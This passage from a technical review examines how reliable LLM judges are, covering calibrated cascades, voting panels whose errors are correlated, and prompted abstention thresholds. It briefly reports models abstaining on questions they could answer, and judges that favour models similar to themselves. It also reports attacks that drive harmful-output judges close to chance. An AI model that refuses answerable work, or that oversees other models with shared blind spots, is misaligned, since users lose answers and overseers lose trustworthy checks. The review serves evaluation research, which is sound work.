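| Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 72B | Simulated annotators | 90.8 | 46.9 | 90.2 | 73.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 72B | Learned score | 94.8 | 51.6 | 92.7 | 79.2 |
| Mistral-7B, Llama 3 70B | Simulated annotators | 72.8 | 37.0 | 74.0 | 59.0 |
| Mistral-7B, Llama 3 70B | Learned score | 82.1 | 42.8 | 77.9 | 64.3 |

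With δ at 10%, all of these figures should be around 90% or higher. The learned score improved all of them, but only two of its eight figures exceed 90%.

Jin and colleagues blame the failures on poorly ordered confidence, but this can't be the whole explanation. A search that stops at the first failed threshold is valid however badly the signal orders the items, so poor ordering should only make it stop early and lose coverage. When the same cascades used the ordinary verdict probability, they met the target on HH-RLHF in none of 1,000 runs. They would have met it far more often if the binomial limit had been working as intended on random splits of one dataset. The search may have continued past failed thresholds, in which case the ordering would matter. A team that adopts the method can check its own code by splitting its labelled items many times and counting how often the target holds.

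The learned score also takes much more computation than simulated annotators. Its input is the judge's probability under every possible subset of each simulated person's five examples, which requires 31 prompts per person and 155 per item, compared with five per item for simulated annotators. The network also needs about 3,000 training examples for each dataset.

### Choosing among many candidates

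Teams often need a judge to pick the best of several answers rather than the better of two. As the number of candidates grows, the judge spreads its probability over more of them, so even a clear favourite may get a low score. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* that thresholds then lose their guarantee. When Qwen2.5 72B judged summaries, the share of runs that met the target fell from 82% with five candidates to 50% with 20.

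To fix this, they have the judge draw up a shortlist first. They use the calibration set to find how many top-ranked candidates the list needs to include the human favourite at least 90% of the time. The judge then picks the top candidate if its lead over the next is large enough, and otherwise abstains. If the pick is also right at least 90% of the time when the favourite is on the list, the two steps give at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% agreement. This also assumes that the shortlist is no more likely to miss the favourite on items where the judge picks a winner than on items in general.

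With the shortlist, at least 91% of runs met the target for every number of candidates. The shortlist also helped cascades. With ten summaries to choose from, ordinary cascades met the 81% target in 64% to 68% of runs, while cascades with a shortlist met it in 91% to 94%. Coverage rose too, from around 60% to between 74% and 81%.

Some of the reported numbers are inconsistent, though. When GPT-OSS-120B chose among ten HH-RLHF answers without a shortlist, agreement averaged 86% across runs, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. Fewer than one run in ten could have fallen below 81% with that spread, whatever the shape of the distribution, but the paper reports that about 21% did. The paper's separate measurements of ordering make the general problem believable. For Qwen2.5 72B on summaries, the share of threshold pairs in the wrong order rose from 14% with five candidates to 34% with 20.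 It is less certain how often the guarantee fails as a result.

### New tasks, new models and new judges

All these guarantees assume that new items resemble the calibration set. Jung and colleagues tested this by calibrating on answers from one group of chatbots and judging answers from another. The cascade still met an 85% target in 91.0% of runs, although its coverage was only 55.4%. This is encouraging for teams evaluating a new model on familiar kinds of question. But they sorted one collection of chatbots into the two groups at random, so the groups were probably more alike than this year's models and next year's will be.

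A change of task is riskier. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, used labels from one task to correct 13 judges' stated confidence, then applied the correction to another task. Across eight kinds of task, including mathematics, summaries and code, this did harm in 34% of transfers. Fitting a simpler correction to 16 labels from the new task did harm in only 9%. The rates are rough because each task had 40 items and most of the judges were small, but a few labels from the new task clearly worked better than a larger set from another task.

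Checking the judge's accuracy on the new task is no substitute for recalibrating it. Afrin and Shihab show that a judge's accuracy can change by the same amount on two new tasks, while the old correction works perfectly on one and is badly wrong on the other. They also prove that no method can guarantee calibration on a new task from unlabelled items alone without assumptions about how the tasks are related.

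A new threshold helps only if the judge can still tell good verdicts from bad ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that attacks on the model under test can remove this ability from judges that detect harmful output. Performance fell close to chance, and one widely used judge's accuracy was as low as 45% on answers from Llama 3.1 8B. No threshold could fix this, but recalibrating on the attacked answers would reveal the problem, because hardly any threshold would pass. A team that kept its old threshold would continue to accept the verdicts.

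A calibration that works for one judged model may also fail for another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) finds that reusing one calibration for several models can distort estimates of their accuracy, and distorts comparisons between them even more. Jung and colleagues' test with unfamiliar chatbots doesn't contradict this, because a cascade can keep its average agreement at 85% while overrating one model and underrating another.

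A judge may change when its provider releases a new version. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends running the new version on a fixed set of items first. If the new version no longer separates those items, the team should not use it. If it ranks them differently, the team should score everything again. A correction is enough only if all the scores have shifted together. In a cascade, replacing the first judge also changes which items reach the others, so the team has to reset every threshold.

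### Who handles the rest

The guarantee covers only the items that get a verdict, and only on average. Suppose a cascade accepts 900 everyday questions with 95% agreement and 100 medical questions with 50% agreement. Its overall agreement is 90.5%, so it meets a 90% target even though its medical verdicts are no better than chance. A team that cares about a particular topic has to calibrate on that topic separately.

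Leaving out the items the cascade doesn't accept can also distort a comparison between models. Suppose model A wins half of the clear-cut comparisons and 60% of the close ones. If the cascade accepts only the clear-cut comparisons, which make up 56% of the total, and the team ignores the rest, the two models will look equal, although A wins 54% of the time overall.

Sending the rest to people helps only if people judge those items better than the cascade does. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human ratings for each of 600 chat items. On average, 90% of raters chose the majority answer on items the cascade accepted, compared with 82% on items it abstained from. This difference is good evidence that simulated annotators pick up real difficulty, but the lower agreement on abstained items also limits what a human reviewer can add.

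GPT-4-turbo agreed with the recorded human choice on 78.5% of all chat items, and the cascade agreed on 85.8% of the 63.2% it accepted. If GPT-4-turbo was about as good as the cascade on the accepted items, it must have agreed on about 66% of the items the cascade passed on. Judging by the spread of the ratings, two people shown one of those remaining items would agree perhaps 70% to 75% of the time. With the earlier costs of 100 for an error and 8 for a review, keeping GPT-4-turbo's verdict on them would cost about 34 per item, and asking one person would cost 33 to 38. This rough estimate mixes results from two agreement targets, but it gives little reason to expect much from a single reviewer who sees only the same two answers.

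A later layer has a better chance of resolving uncertain cases when it has extra information. Badshah and colleagues built a fact-checking judge that searches the web when it is unsure. It applies one confidence threshold before the search and another after it, both checked with a binomial test. With a 20% error limit and Qwen3-8B judging answers from another copy of itself, the search raised coverage from 7% to 82% on one set of factual questions. For answers to the same questions from the larger Llama 3.1 70B, coverage rose less, from 22% to 47%. Searching made the judge less certain in 14% to 29% of cases, and the second threshold then allowed it to abstain.

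Search results change over time, which could have invalidated the second threshold. When the researchers repeated the searches three months later, most of the top three pages had changed, but the average error rate stayed within the limit at every level they tested. Their proof is weaker than these results suggest, because it covers only a pair of thresholds fixed in advance. In the main experiments, they tried many pairs and kept the one with the highest coverage, without making the tests stricter to account for the number of pairs tried. They also report a more cautious version that makes this adjustment.

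## Panels of judges that agree and are wrong

A cascade calls one judge at a time. Many teams instead collect several votes on every item, from different judges or from one judge asked repeatedly, and treat the share of votes for the most popular answer as a measure of confidence. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, tried this on predicting which of two versions of a web page won a real A/B test. An A/B test shows each version to a random share of visitors and counts how many buy or sign up, so the right answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The votes were very consistent but predicted the winners only slightly better than chance.

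Dooskin wrote the paper with the technical staff of Squoosh, a company that sells predictions of this kind. The paper reports many failed experiments, which counts in its favour, but the general claim that judges agree on wrong answers needs support from people with no commercial interest in it.

### Predicting 330 web-page tests

The tests came from the case library of an agency that redesigns web pages. Google's Gemini 3 Flash voted 16 to 20 times on each test, using screenshots of both versions of the page in varying order. The changed page had won 76% of the tests with a recorded winner, so a judge that always picked it would be right about three times in four.

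Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the judge would pick the winner if it chose at random but picked each side as often as it does now. Suppose the changed page wins 76 of 100 tests, and a judge picks the changed page in 70 of the 100 and the correct winner in 66 of the 100. Chance agreement is 0.70 × 0.76 + 0.30 × 0.24 = 0.604, so kappa is (0.66 − 0.604) / (1 − 0.604), or 0.14, compared with 1 for a perfect judge. A judge that always picked the changed page would be more accurate, at 76%, but would have a kappa of zero.

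Across all 330 tests, Gemini's kappa was 0.141. But 44% of the recorded winners came from tests without a statistically significant difference, so the agency may have named the wrong winner in many of them. On the 150 significant tests, kappa was 0.108, with a 95% interval that included zero.

Dooskin then let the panel abstain unless one version led by a large enough margin, defined as the difference between the two vote counts divided by the total. A margin of 0.6 requires at least 16 of 20 votes.

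| Margin required | Coverage | Kappa, all tests | Kappa, significant tests (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.141 | 0.108 (−0.049 to 0.264) |
| 0.6 | 49% | 0.294 | 0.311 (0.025 to 0.555) |
| 0.8 | 38% | 0.301 | 0.267 (−0.045 to 0.556) |
| Unanimous | 25% | 0.268 | 0.165 (−0.151 to 0.492) |

The 0.311 is the paper's best result, but it is fragile because its interval runs from almost no skill to moderate skill, and Dooskin picked the 0.6 margin after looking at all four margins. If a bigger majority meant a more reliable verdict, kappa should keep rising down the last column. It falls, though the intervals are too wide to say that the decline is real.

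Squoosh next ran the panel on 109 tests held out from the earlier calibration. Squoosh had decided in advance to count only unanimous verdicts. The panel was unanimous on 33 tests and got 25 of them right, or 76%. The changed page had won 31 of the 33, so always picking it would have scored 94%. The panel picked the original page six times and was wrong every time, and it missed both tests that the original had won. Kappa was −0.100.

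This doesn't settle whether the gate works. If the panel had called those two tests correctly, kappa would have been 0.34 instead of −0.10. Dooskin estimated that a proper test needs about 140 unanimous verdicts. The gate that produced the 0.311 also remains untested on new data, because the held-out run used a stricter one.

### How 16 votes can amount to two

Averaging votes, like adding up rubric criteria, removes less noise when the errors are correlated. If every pair of n votes has a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be if they were independent. Dividing the number of votes by this factor gives the number of independent votes that would produce an equally precise average:

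effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 16 votes and a correlation of 0.4, the effective number of votes is 16 / 7, or about 2.3. Asking 160 times instead of 16 would raise it only to about 2.5, because the effective number can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation. In three of Squoosh's 16-vote panels, the correlation ranged from 0.34 to 0.51, so each panel had between 1.9 and 2.6 effective votes.

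Dooskin applied the formula to the judges' votes, not their errors, so a panel that was always right would vote unanimously and also count as a single effective vote. *RoPoLL*, a 2026 paper on judge panels, has the same problem, because it uses correlations between scores to put the ceiling for a pool of 13 judges at 1.4 to 2 votes. The agreement in Squoosh's case is suspicious because it had so little to do with the outcomes. Gemini 3 Flash and the more expensive Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.74 on 159 tests, while each agreed with the real winners at only about 0.2. Two different prompts for Flash agreed with each other at 0.88.

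Repeating the exercise would not have revealed the problem. An earlier run, with a different panel size, had covered 31 of the 33 held-out tests with unanimous verdicts, and it picked the same page as the later run in all 31. In one of them, all 36 votes from the two runs went to an interactive sign-up flow, though the plain sign-up page had won. Asking a model again mostly measures its existing preference more precisely. A judge that always favours the first answer it reads would be perfectly repeatable, and *Reliability without Validity* (2026) notes that judges can have a test–retest reliability above 0.95 and still have a severe bias of this sort. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured stability under irrelevant changes, such as length or format, separately from sensitivity to changes that should alter the verdict. Among judges whose verdicts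 were stable, stability averaged 0.945, but sensitivity was only 0.319.

People did no better on the web pages. Squoosh had 15 practitioners with at least two years' experience of A/B testing predict the outcomes of 50 tests that had significant results. Their predictions had an average kappa of 0.53 with one another and a kappa of −0.03 with the outcomes, and their majority vote was right on 24 of the 50. Dooskin suggests that people and models may have absorbed the same folk wisdom about what makes a good web page.

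### Errors shared across companies

Models from different companies can still agree on wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random picks among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. That baseline is a little low because some wrong options are more tempting than others to anybody. But this doesn't explain why the more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

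Shared errors also affect which models a judge favours. A judge that believes a wrong answer will mark it correct when another model gives it. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested nine judges on 39 models. They measured similarity with a relative of kappa, which shows how much two models agree beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama was more accurate, by 51% to 41%, on a multiple-choice version of the questions. These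 models are old, but similarity rose with capability across 130 models, so the problem may well be worse in newer judges.

Several studies have calculated effective votes from correlations between judges' errors, which avoids the problem with Squoosh's figure. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, using 1,000 sentence pairs that were each labelled by 100 people. *SynthAVE* (2026) covers product labelling for online shops. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared judges on pairs of chatbot answers. One panel used five small open models with two prompts each, and a separate panel used GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

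| Panel | Votes | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, nine models | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*, combinations of model and prompt | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, small models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, large models | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

Kohli's panel of nine models was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best single member on 71.8%. In a simulation where the models kept their individual error patterns but erred independently, the majority was right roughly 94% of the time. Weighting the votes by each model's accuracy closed less than 1% of the gap between the actual and simulated panels.

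Wrong reference labels may explain part of the high correlation among the large models' errors. Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong, and three judges each err independently on a random 4% of pairs. All three will usually judge the mislabelled pairs correctly and be marked wrong. Each judge will appear to be 92% accurate, with an error correlation of 0.46, even though the judges have no shared weakness. Hossain and colleagues' large models were 92% accurate with a correlation of 0.56. The researchers found that random label errors barely changed the correlation, but they checked this for the small models, whose many real mistakes would mask the effect of a few bad labels. Label errors could also explain part of the trend towards more similar errors in better models.

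A team also shouldn't choose its panel by effective votes alone, because a few accurate judges can outperform a larger group of less accurate ones even if they share more of their errors. Adding five small models to six large ones raised the effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8 and the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. But a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3% with 1.4 effective votes.

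The number matters more when a team tests whether one system is better than another. Ten judges voting on 100 pairs produce 1,000 votes, but not 1,000 independent observations. On one category of questions, Hossain and colleagues found a statistically significant difference in 79% of samples when they counted every vote as a separate observation, but in only 52% when they counted each pair once. On mathematics questions, the two tests almost always gave the same result.

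### What a unanimous verdict is worth

Kohli's nine models were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 90.9% of those verdicts were correct. On the other 681 items, the majority was right 63.1% of the time, and these items accounted for 251 of the panel's 280 errors. Agreement was therefore useful for ranking items by how likely the verdict was to be correct, even though the judges' errors were far from independent.

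The panel's agreement was much less useful as a probability. Nine independent judges of this quality would almost never be unanimous and wrong, but this panel was wrong on 29 of its 319 unanimous verdicts, or 9%. A pipeline that multiplied the judges' odds, as if their judgments were independent, would treat those 29 verdicts as practically certain. A team that sent every split item to a flawless reviewer would need 681 reviews and would still miss all 29 errors.

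Some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements with the human majority label, because Kohli chose a third of the items from those on which people disagreed most. But the panel had only 2.7 effective votes even on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

Unanimity is stronger evidence of a correct answer when judges work out their own answers before comparing them. In *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), four models from different developers solved problems separately. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, all four agreed on 85%, and 99.5% of those unanimous answers were right. Models that get such problems wrong tend to give different answers, because so many wrong answers are possible. On graduate-level science questions, only 20 of 26 unanimous answers (77%) were right. The shared mistakes included giving a quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question called for another. On a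 broader multiple-choice test, the models agreed on 48% of the questions, and 70% of those answers were right. The panel's overall accuracy on these last two tests was far below what such models normally achieve, so a fault in collecting the answers may have contributed to the errors.

Repeated votes from a single judge are even less reassuring. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 judges on 350 pairs of answers, each with one correct and one subtly wrong. It compared three measures of confidence: the judge's stated confidence, the share of ten repeated votes that went to the winner, and verdict probability. GPT-4o was right about half the time with all three, and its calibration errors were 39, 47 and 45 percentage points respectively. Repeating the question made it look more certain than asking how confident it was. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model,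 did much better with repeated votes, with 85% accuracy and a calibration error of 7 points.

The gaps for the weaker judges may be exaggerated. One judge scored 20% on a two-way choice, far worse than guessing. The scoring probably counted more than wrong picks as errors, such as unusable replies.

Tian and colleagues also had one model make the final decision after reading the other judges' verdicts and written reasons. With Qwen3-235B in this role, accuracy was 86%, compared with 80% for a majority vote, and the calibration error fell from 11 points to 6. With GPT-4o, accuracy was 50%. The final model can check the judges' reasons, which a vote count leaves out, but only if it is capable enough to do so.

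### Changing the wording instead of the judge

*When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan, 2026) gets a second opinion from the same model by showing it another version of each post. The study used software to rewrite 3,017 English posts in a mixture of Tamil and English, as many bilingual people write online. A small language model trained on English posts estimated the probability that each version was hateful. The system allowed posts below 3.1%, flagged those above 80% and sent the rest to human review.

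The two versions of a post led to different actions about 27% of the time. Because the versions were meant to say the same thing, the researchers treated a difference in action as a sign of uncertainty and sent those posts to review. They compared this with an ordinary confidence rule, which looked only at the mixed-language version and sent it to review if the model's confidence in its label was below 96.5%.

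| Rule for mixed-language posts | Hateful posts allowed | Harmless posts flagged | Posts sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original thresholds | 1.1% | 10.4% | 29.7% |
| Confidence in one version | 1.6% | 3.2% | 41.7% |
| Disagreement between versions | 0.3% | 4.6% | 35.5% |

Neither rule is better on every measure. If half the posts were hateful, both would leave about 2.4 automatic errors per 100 posts, down from 5.8 with the original thresholds. The disagreement rule would require 6 extra reviews per 100 posts and the confidence rule 12. A platform that worries mainly about missing hateful posts would prefer the disagreement rule, while one that worries mainly about silencing harmless ones might choose the confidence rule despite the additional reviews.

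The comparison favors the disagreement rule, however, because that rule could use the original English post, on which the model is more reliable. Real mixed-language posts have no English original, so the platform would have to translate them, which would add expense and mistakes. The researchers did not test the rule with such translations, nor did they test a calibrated version of the confidence rule. More reviews also mean more delay and scrutiny for people who mix languages.

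### Why a split tells more than a consensus

If two versions of a post mean the same thing and the system allows one but flags the other, one of those actions must be wrong, whatever the correlation between them. When the actions match, both can be wrong. The disagreement rule still flagged 4.6% of harmless posts, and the model had flagged both versions of each one.

A split is therefore a reasonable trigger for review if the item has one right answer and the reviewer is more likely than the panel to find it. On an indeterminate item, both sides may be right. Splits are most informative when the votes differ in something that affects the judge's mistakes, such as the item's wording or the model used as judge.

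Agreement can justify skipping review only after a team has measured how often the panel's unanimous verdicts are wrong on labelled items like those it will grade in use. The team can then set a voting threshold as it would any other confidence threshold. The labels must come from outside the panel and, where possible, from outcomes instead of opinions, since Squoosh's 15 experts would have endorsed many of the wrong answers. The team must also keep sending a random sample of unanimous items to review, because reviewing only split votes would miss every error that all the judges share.

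## Models told the penalty for a wrong answer

In the cascades and panels above, software outside the judge decided which verdicts were confident enough to keep. A team could instead write the threshold into the prompt and let the model decide when to abstain. This requires neither the model's probabilities nor a labelled calibration set, but it works only if the model follows the threshold. In experiments on question answering, small models mostly didn't follow it, and large ones followed it only partly.

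### The scoring rule

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed the threshold as a way to grade models. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. They would instead tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and score it as follows:

- correct answer: 1 point
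- "I don't know": 0 points
- wrong answer: −t/(1 − t) points

If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is above t. At t = 0.75, an error costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2 by mistake, which would put the break-even point at 67%.) A model that is 80% sure gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, while one that is 60% sure loses 0.6.

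Giving 1 point for a right answer, 0.75 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer creates the same incentive. Subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 gives the first version's scores of 1, 0 and −3. Both versions apply Chow's rule and tell the model the penalties for wrong answers and abstentions.

Penalizing wrong answers can reverse the ranking of two models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compared two older OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. With no scoring rule stated, o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and skipped the rest. o4-mini ranks first on accuracy. If each error loses 3 points, GPT-5-mini ranks first, with an average of −0.46 per question against −2.10 for o4-mini, though both score below the zero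 they would have earned by skipping every question.

A grader could apply the penalty without stating it, but then a model can't adjust its caution to match. Kalai and colleagues tested the effect of stating it on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. With one exception, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. At a penalty of 1, stating the rule raised Grok's average score from 0.02 to 0.22 and Gemini's from 0.43 to 0.46. But all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which means that fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9.

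A negative score could mean that the model ignored the threshold or that it applied the threshold to an inflated estimate of its own accuracy.

### More abstentions at every threshold

In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tried to separate these explanations. The main tests put short factual questions to four small open models: OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B. Each was tested at three stages of training, giving 12 versions.

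The prompt told the model that abstaining would earn a fraction t of a full mark, and that it should abstain if its probability of being correct was below t. On 500 of the questions, Moon also tested adding one line: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." Varying the line and the threshold separately let Moon tell whether a model was responding to the threshold or just to the mention of abstaining. The table shows the percentage of questions on which models abstained. Phi-4, a 14B model, was one of eight additional models.

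| Models | Prompt | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 | Without the line | 4 | 24 | 20 | 19 |
| Average of the 12 | With the line | 54 | 93 | 91 | 92 |
| Phi-4 | Without the line | 6 | 17 | 16 | 14 |
| Phi-4 | With the line | 18 | 38 | 40 | 41 |

At t = 0.75, the extra line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but it lowered it by 0.8 percentage points with the line and 5.5 without it. A team that tested only one threshold could easily have taken the 91% as evidence that the models were following the rule.

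Abstention was already at 93%, so it had little room to rise. But four of the additional models, including Phi-4, abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the line, and their rates rose by at most 3.4 points.

The 12 models might also have been following the rule but had very low confidence in their answers, since a model that puts nearly every answer below 50% should abstain at all three thresholds. Moon accepts that most decisions made with the extra line fit this explanation. Even so, the models would have missed many correct answers by abstaining. When Moon had them answer everything and kept only answers with a corrected confidence above 50%, the kept answers covered 46% of the questions, and 71% of them were right.

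Without the line, some decisions contradicted each other. A model that declines a question at t = 0.5 has put its chance of being right below 50%, so it shouldn't answer the same question at t = 0.9. Across five thresholds, the 12 models reversed themselves this way on an average of 13.5% of questions, and one model did so on 40%. The count depends on what qualifies as an abstention, because many replies hedged without declining outright. When Moon counted as abstentions only replies that declined in their first sentence, reversals fell to 2.3% or less for every model except the OLMo 3 versions, where they were at least 32%.

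The wording made more difference than the threshold. At t = 0.75, models abstained an average of 10% of the time with one paraphrase of the rule, 35% with another and 24% with the rule written as point penalties. They abstained an average of 55% of the time when the instruction was "If you do not know the answer, say 'I don't know'", with no threshold.

### Giving the model the probability

Moon then removed the need for the models to estimate their own accuracy. In the prompts for 50 questions, Moon included the model's earlier answer and a stated probability that it was correct, and asked the model whether to give that answer or abstain. At a stated probability of 80%, the rule is to answer if t is 0.5 and abstain if t is 0.9.

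Moon's measure of response to the threshold is 1 for a model that switches exactly as the rule requires and 0 for one that ignores it. The 12 models averaged 0.037. Because the measure penalizes gradual responses, a model that shifted smoothly around the right thresholds could score as low as 0.22, but that is still far above the average. The responses of Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 also depended considerably on the models' own assessment of the answer, so the test didn't fully isolate their use of the threshold.

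The average rose to 0.182 when the prompt described the choice abstractly, without a question or an answer. Some larger models did better with the question present, including Qwen3-14B (0.46) and Phi-4 (0.31). Yet these two barely changed their abstentions on their own answers when the threshold rose, so a model that can compare two numbers in a prompt may not make that comparison when answering.

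These results come from models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the strongest judges. They are more relevant to the first judge in a cascade, which is often about this size. Larger models can also depart from the rule, sometimes by abstaining too often. Moon cites work by Kumaran and colleagues (2026) in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of items at a stated threshold of only 10%.

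### Confident answers when every option is wrong

Following the threshold perfectly would not help a model that is confident in its mistakes. Demir (2026) tested this in *Commit or Abstain?* with a legal task in which the model reads a passage that cites a case and chooses which of several holdings (statements of what a court decided) the case is cited for. Demir added the option "none of these" to every item and, in 31% of the items, replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case.

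In a pilot with 1,000 items, GPT-6 Luna, an inexpensive OpenAI model, gave an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. When no holding was correct, it still picked one 60% of the time, with an average confidence of 91. For the average to be that high, at least six in ten of these wrong picks must have had a confidence above 75. The model could have made those picks even while obeying an instruction to answer only when more than 75% confident.

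The confidence scores had some use, since rejecting every answer scored below 0.90 cut the wrong picks to about the level that Demir achieved by adding a second model as a check. But finding out that 0.90 was a good cut-off took labelled items, which the prompted threshold was supposed to make unnecessary.

In the main study, which had 5,314 items and didn't ask for confidence, six language models picked a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of the cases where none was correct. Demir also tested Jev and three other models that return probabilities instead of text. Jev was the most cautious of all ten models, picking a wrong holding in only 30% of those cases, but it also chose "none" in 26% of the cases where a correct holding was present. Perplexity's pplx-decider picked a wrong holding more often, in 56.5% of the cases where none was correct, but chose "none" in only 1.8% of the cases where a correct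 holding was present.

Yet pplx-decider's probability of "none" was better at separating items with a correct holding from those without one, with an AUROC of 0.887 against Jev's 0.784. By lowering the threshold for choosing "none", a user could raise the share of items without a correct holding that pplx-decider catches from 43.5% to 57.7%, though the share of other items it wrongly rejects would rise from 1.8% to 4.2%. The user can make this adjustment only if the model outputs its probabilities.

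### An "unknown" option for judges

In all these experiments, the models answered questions rather than judging other models' answers. A judge may behave differently, since checking an answer can be easier than finding one, and a judge often has a reference answer or a rubric.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, recommends giving an LLM judge a way to decline to give a verdict, such as an instruction to return "Unknown" when it lacks enough information, so that it doesn't hallucinate one. The guide also recommends calibrating judges closely against human experts. It gives no data on how the "Unknown" option affects accuracy.

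The closest evidence again comes from models answering questions, though the task resembled judging. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked three inexpensive commercial models whether a conclusion was true or false given a set of statements. Every item had a definite answer. When "Unknown" was added as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect.

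When Ling and colleagues removed the option to skip and asked again about the skipped items, the models got about 66% right. The researchers conclude that the models had been declining questions they could answer. Whether the models should have answered depends on the penalty for an error. If a correct answer earns 1 point, answering at 66% accuracy gains an average of 0.32 points per item with a 1-point penalty, but loses 0.36 with a 3-point penalty. The prompt didn't state a penalty, so the models had no information about which applied.

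The abstentions were also informative. When the models chose "true" or "false" despite having the extra option, they were right about 91% of the time, far more often than on the items they skipped. They also chose "Unknown" much more often on a separate set of items where it was the correct answer.

Adding "Unknown" made little difference on questions with four options. A judge that marks answers "correct" or "incorrect" is closer to the true-or-false format, so it may be more prone to abstain unnecessarily than a judge choosing from a longer list. Larger models in the Gemma family overused "Unknown" less than smaller ones did.

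Anthropic's wording has an advantage over a bare "Unknown" because it ties the option to missing information. If a judge has to check whether an AI agent issued a refund and the record doesn't include the payment system's reply, "Unknown" shows what the next layer needs to fetch. The option is less useful for a close call because, like a human rater's "no opinion", it doesn't show which way the judge leans.

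A team can test the "Unknown" option by running its judge on labelled items with and without the option, then checking how accurate the forced verdicts are on the items the judge had marked "Unknown". If they are nearly as accurate as the rest, the team mostly loses good verdicts by offering the option.

### Prompt or later layer

The right threshold depends on what happens to an item after the judge abstains. With the costs used earlier, the threshold is 92% confidence if the reviewer is perfect, which requires a stated penalty of 11.5 points. If the reviewer errs on 10% of such items, the threshold is 82% and the penalty about 4.6 points. If the threshold is in the judge's prompt, the team has to rewrite the prompt and rerun the judge whenever it changes reviewers. If the judge instead reports its confidence with each verdict, a later layer can apply the new threshold to existing verdicts.

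Moon compared the two arrangements on the 12 small models. In the external version, the model answered every question and then, in a new conversation, gave a probability that its answer was correct. Software adjusted this probability using labelled questions and kept the answer if the adjusted probability was above t. The scores below are points per 100 questions under the penalty for threshold t.

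| Threshold | Answered, "I abstain" line | Answered, external | Score, "I abstain" line | Score, external |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | 5 | 18 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | 3 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | −5 | 1 |

Only the external threshold made the models more selective as the penalty rose. It scored clearly higher at 0.5, but at 0.75 and 0.9 regrading two or three replies per model would have erased its advantage. It probably did better at 0.5 by letting more answers through, because Moon found no clear sign that it picked better answers when both methods answered the same number of questions.

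Without the adjustment, a threshold on the probabilities lost about 40 points per 100 questions at t = 0.75. The adjustment also needed labels from similar questions. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied it to PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, the external threshold answered 29% of questions at t = 0.75 and scored worse than both the "I abstain" line and abstaining on everything.

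Another option is to train the model to apply the threshold itself. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on examples with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, but at an untrained threshold of 0.3 it answered fewer questions than at 0.5. Training on four thresholds corrected this. But when asked to reply in a few words, both versions answered about 93% of questions at a threshold of 0.75, up from 5% or fewer. Other training methods may do better. Moon reports that Mohamadi and colleagues (2025) found that models trained for a single penalty beat an external threshold when the penalty was high.

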